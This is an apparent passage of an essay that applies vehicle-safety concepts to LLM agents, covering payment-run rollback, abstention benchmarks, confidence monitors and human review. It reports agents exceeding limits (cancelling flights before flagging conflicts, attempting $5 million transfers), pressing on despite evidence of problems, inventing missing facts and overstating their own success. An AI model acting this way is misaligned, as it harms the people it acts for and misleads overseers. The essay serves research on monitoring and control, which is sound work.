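| ODD | Task specification: permitted tasks, data, tools and amounts | Users write requests in ordinary language and leave requirements out |
| Sensor check | Checks on outputs and tool results, such as tests and totals | An output can pass every check and still be wrong |
| Simpler fallback | A read-only tool, a fixed script or a person | The narrower tool may be unable to finish the task |
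| Minimal risk condition | A pause that someone can resume or reverse | Actions outside the agent's own system have already taken effect |

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the automotive terms directly to agents. It defines the ODD as a certified subset of the possible states of the world. A monitor estimates the current state, and the fallback selects normal operation, a degraded mode or a minimal risk condition, which restricts the agent's plan or hands control to a person. This ODD covers permission as well as ability, so a crowded hospital corridor can be outside a robot's ODD at an hour when hospital policy forbids crossing it, even if the robot is able to cross.

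An agent's permissions are easier to enforce than the limits of its competence. Ordinary software can refuse any payment above €5,000, whatever the model generates, just as the simple component in a Simplex design can override the complex one. Competence is harder to specify because a task like "sort out these invoices" has no equivalent of the numerical limits on aircraft position in the ODD for runway detection.

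Output checks have a similar gap. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats valid format, permission and reversibility as independent guarantees. None of them guarantees that the action is right. For example, a payment can be correctly formatted and within the agent's authority but addressed to the wrong supplier.

### Stopping halfway through a payment run

A car that has stopped at the roadside is usually in a better position than an agent that stops partway through a batch of payments. Suppose an agent has to pay 400 supplier invoices, and the bank's service fails to reply to payment 181. If the agent stops there, 180 suppliers have been paid, 219 have not, and nobody knows whether the remaining one has.

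*ACRFence* (2026) explains why it is dangerous for an agent to recover by restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, and running the task again. Restoring the checkpoint resets the agent's records but not the bank's. The language model then generates a new reference for the same payment, and the bank accepts it as a new transaction. If the checkpoint dates from the start of the run, the agent could pay all 180 suppliers twice. *ACRFence* cites an industry study that found no built-in protection against duplicate execution in three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and Google ADK.

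Deleting part of the conversation does not help either, because it does not undo file writes or outgoing requests (*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). A complete rollback must also remove the abandoned steps from the agent's history and memory, or the agent may load them again later.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes rolling back a stored fact, a partly finished workflow, and an external effect such as a payment or deletion. It found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that rollback of external effects was rarer still. Engineers therefore have to design the payment run so that it rarely needs undoing:

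1. **Check first.** The agent uses read-only tools to verify all 400 invoices, and a person approves the final list.
2. **Fix the references.** Ordinary software assigns one permanent reference to each invoice, and the bank's service rejects repeats.
3. **Stage the payments.** The agent puts payments in a queue. A separate program releases 20 at a time and compares the bank's records with the approved list before it releases more.
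4. **Pause on any mismatch.** The program releases nothing further and looks up payment 181 by its original reference.
5. **Hand over a precise state.** The finance team receives a list of which invoices are paid, unpaid and unknown.

Some evidence supports the third step. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which holding external actions in a buffer for validation reduced irreversible mistakes.

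If a wrong payment has already gone out, the company needs a compensating action. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea to the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. Engineers split a long transaction into steps and define a compensating action for each one. After a failure, the system runs those actions in reverse order. SagaLLM, a recent version for agents, uses a language model to generate the compensating actions when it builds the workflow. This works well for a hotel booking with free cancellation, but for a payment the compensating action is a refund request, which the supplier may ignore.

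True rollback is possible when the agent's whole environment is a copy. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps a record of the failed attempt for the agent to use in the next one. This suits an agent that edits code in a sandbox, but not one that acts on outside systems, such as a bank's, which a company cannot snapshot and restore.

The payment run also has an equivalent of stopping distance, which is the number of irreversible actions between the first error and the halt. If the agent sends two payments a second and a monitor takes a minute to detect a wrong exchange rate, 120 wrong payments go out. Unlike a moving car, a payment run can pause while the monitor works. If the program releases 20 payments at a time and the check between batches catches the error, at most 20 wrong payments go out, however long the check takes.

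A paused payment run, like a vehicle's minimal risk condition, is not always safe, because it may delay wages due that day. The company should decide in advance who can finish the run by hand.

The order of the steps also matters. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling a flight and rebooking on another. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another simulated task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only an insufficient balance blocked the transfers. A fixed limit in the payment service would have blocked them reliably.

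### Do models decline when they should?

These safeguards limit the damage from an error, but something still has to detect it. In the simplest approach, called abstention, the model itself detects that it lacks the knowledge or information it needs and declines to answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Some of the others are mathematics and science problems with the information needed to solve them removed. Another language model classified each response as abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

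Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, and letting them reason for longer generally made them worse at abstaining. They often invented missing information, even when their reasoning had expressed uncertainty. A carefully written instruction improved abstention but did not solve the problem.

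Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading is partly to blame. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, which is always better than nothing. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, guessing pays only when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

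If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, a one-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a nine-point penalty only above 90%. Developers who optimise their models for benchmarks without such a penalty therefore reward confident guessing. Kalai and colleagues want the scoring of the main benchmarks changed, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh those benchmarks.

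"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that some errors arise when a model first learns from a large body of text. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training can teach it to decline such questions.

*AbstentionBench* offers some support for the grading argument. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive stages of one model's training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. A better scoring rule can reward abstention, but the model also needs some internal signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

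Results from late 2026 show that developers can now train models to decline many factual questions they would get wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) scores factual questions with a penalty for wrong answers and none for declining. The table is worked out from its published scores, so the figures are approximate:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Error rate among full answers |
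|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but a user who relies on every answer is safer with Gemini 4 Carbon. Vehicle monitors involve the same trade-off between residual hazard and availability. Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it does not answer correctly.

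The questions are deliberately hard, so these are not error rates for everyday use. Such figures also depend heavily on how the tester measures them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. Declining an obscure factual question is also a different skill from recognising that a request lacks a crucial detail.

### Signals for an outside monitor

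Engineers who do not want to rely on the model to decline can build a monitor that scores each answer based on the model's stated confidence, disagreement among repeated answers, or the model's internal activity.

*Semantic entropy* measures disagreement in meaning, so that two phrasings of the same answer do not count as a conflict. According to *HalluScan* (2026), the monitor samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If *p*_k is the share of answers in group *k*, then

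*H* = −Σ_k *p*_k log *p*_k

Suppose the accounts agent answers the question "When is this invoice due?" ten times. If six answers say 1 March, three say 1 April and one says 1 May, the entropy of the answers is 1.30 bits, which suggests the agent is guessing. If all ten say 1 March, the entropy is zero.

The date can still be wrong when the entropy is zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that when every sample repeats the same wrong answer, semantic entropy rates it as reliable. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes the same weakness in other methods that compare samples. Such methods detect arbitrary mistakes, which vary from one attempt to the next, but miss consistent ones. A consistent mistake is the language-model equivalent of patch B, the person in reflective strips whom the network confidently labelled as background.

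A model's internal activations can indicate whether its answer will be right better than its text does. A *probe* is a small classifier that engineers train on these activations to predict whether the answer will be right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested probes on three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using activations from after the model had processed a question but before it had produced a word. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other kinds of factual question, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

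Reasoning makes the signal harder to read. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on a model set to reason at length had an AUROC of only 0.64 in one test, while a small neural network reached 0.76. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also found that non-linear probes beat linear ones in every model and layer it tested. It concludes that a single linear direction holds much, but not all, of the signal.

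A probe could be especially useful when a model's answer does not match its internal activity. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, yet often fail to say when it is not. A monitor could use that representation to trigger a fallback, but it needs access to the activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually does not have.

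### Predicting success on a whole task

Reliable confidence scores for each of an agent's steps do not give a reliable score for the whole task, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show formally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and a run succeeds only if every step is right. The success rate then depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. If errors are independent, 36% of runs succeed. If all the errors fall in the same 2% of runs, 98% succeed, and if every run has exactly one error, none succeed. In real runs by four models, Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were related, so multiplying the step scores is not a safe way to estimate the chance that a run succeeds.

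In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents directly for the probability of success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files in real software projects. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, during it, and after inspecting the finished code. In one variant, the researchers told this agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

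| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the task | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The overconfidence is large, but it is easier to fix than the poor ranking of tasks by their chance of success. The AUROC values, which measure ranking, are all close to 0.5, the value for random guessing. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01 but did not improve the ranking. A monitor needs the ranking to choose which results to check. An agent that predicted 35% for every task and succeeded on 35% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions would be useless for making that choice.

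Seeing the finished code did not improve the estimates. Those made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better for all three models, although the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing agent's confidence. Changes in the estimate during the task were no more useful, since Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the size of the gap may have changed.

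Other studies compare stated confidence with a simpler signal, the number of steps taken so far, since a long run is often a sign of trouble. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat this baseline. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small agents on simulated household tasks. Among attempts at the same task, the agents' confidence had an AUROC of about 0.65, while step count alone scored 0.75 for one agent and 0.68 for the other. A team should try a step counter before it builds anything more elaborate.

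Experience helps some models judge which tasks to attempt. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) let models choose whether to attempt tasks in which failure was costly. Many remained overconfident after repeated failures, but the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and made better choices.

### When agents ask for help

An agent that poorly estimates its own chance of success will also make poor decisions about when to stop and ask. Liu and colleagues built *AgentAbstain* from 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, one version is safe to carry out, and the other contains a single reason to stop, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

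The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and stopped on 59.1% of those they should not have done. They were no more careful with tasks that changed something than with tasks that only required a report. When the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant evidence. In those cases, the agent continued despite having evidence of the problem, which the car in the silent-failure examples lacked.

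A model can look more careful than it is in tests where it only judges a proposed action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios and asked whether they would act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer-science students supplied the reference answers. Models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of those where the students would have acted.

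Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as real tasks with simulated tools. All ten asked less often than they had when judging the scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The second test also hid the proposed action and changed the response format, so it does not show what caused the drop. But when Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule that settled each case, they followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. A company should therefore write down which actions need approval instead of leaving this to the agent's judgement.

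Agents also ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question more than 5% of the time.

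Needless questions use up human attention that another agent may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents waiting for the same person, much like robotaxis queuing for remote help. An agent can keep searching while it waits and withdraw its question if it finds the answer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in real use, its programming agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have asked at the right moments.

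### What reviewers catch

Many products ask for approval before every action instead of deciding when to ask. People soon stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so some had switched to watching for problems.

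*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same cases, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's proposal to send people only the uncertain or high-impact actions. There could be few of these, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its agents' actions were irreversible.

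Even careful reviewers miss many errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to check a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web. They used either the agent's normal display or a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

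The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the normal display and 13 of 24 with the new one. The new display helped them find errors faster, but when they missed one, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The sample is small, but an approval step that catches about half of the errors is a weak safeguard for an irreversible payment.

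### Advantages and gaps

Several parts of the method are easier to apply to software than to vehicles. Engineers can replay a failed run from its log, with the same tool responses, and test whether a new monitor would have caught the error. They can run the agent on a copy of the company's data before it touches the original. Unlike a moving vehicle, an agent can also pause for slow checks, including several that run in parallel.

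The value of parallel checks depends on how independent they are. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models from different companies to predict the outcome of a task in advance, all three agreed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. An agent has no second kind of sensor comparable to a car's lidar. The nearest equivalent is evidence from outside any model, such as a bank's records or a test that runs the code.

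Agents differ from robotaxis most in the breadth of their work. Robotaxi companies restrict their vehicles to mapped streets, but agents are often sold as general assistants, and each new kind of request may be outside the model's scope. A company can narrow the domain by giving an agent one job, such as paying approved suppliers, with a short list of tools and written rules for approval. The job produces thousands of similar cases, so the company can measure an error rate. By the rule of three, 3,000 checked payments without an error would support a claim of fewer than one wrong payment in 1,000, until the company changes the model.
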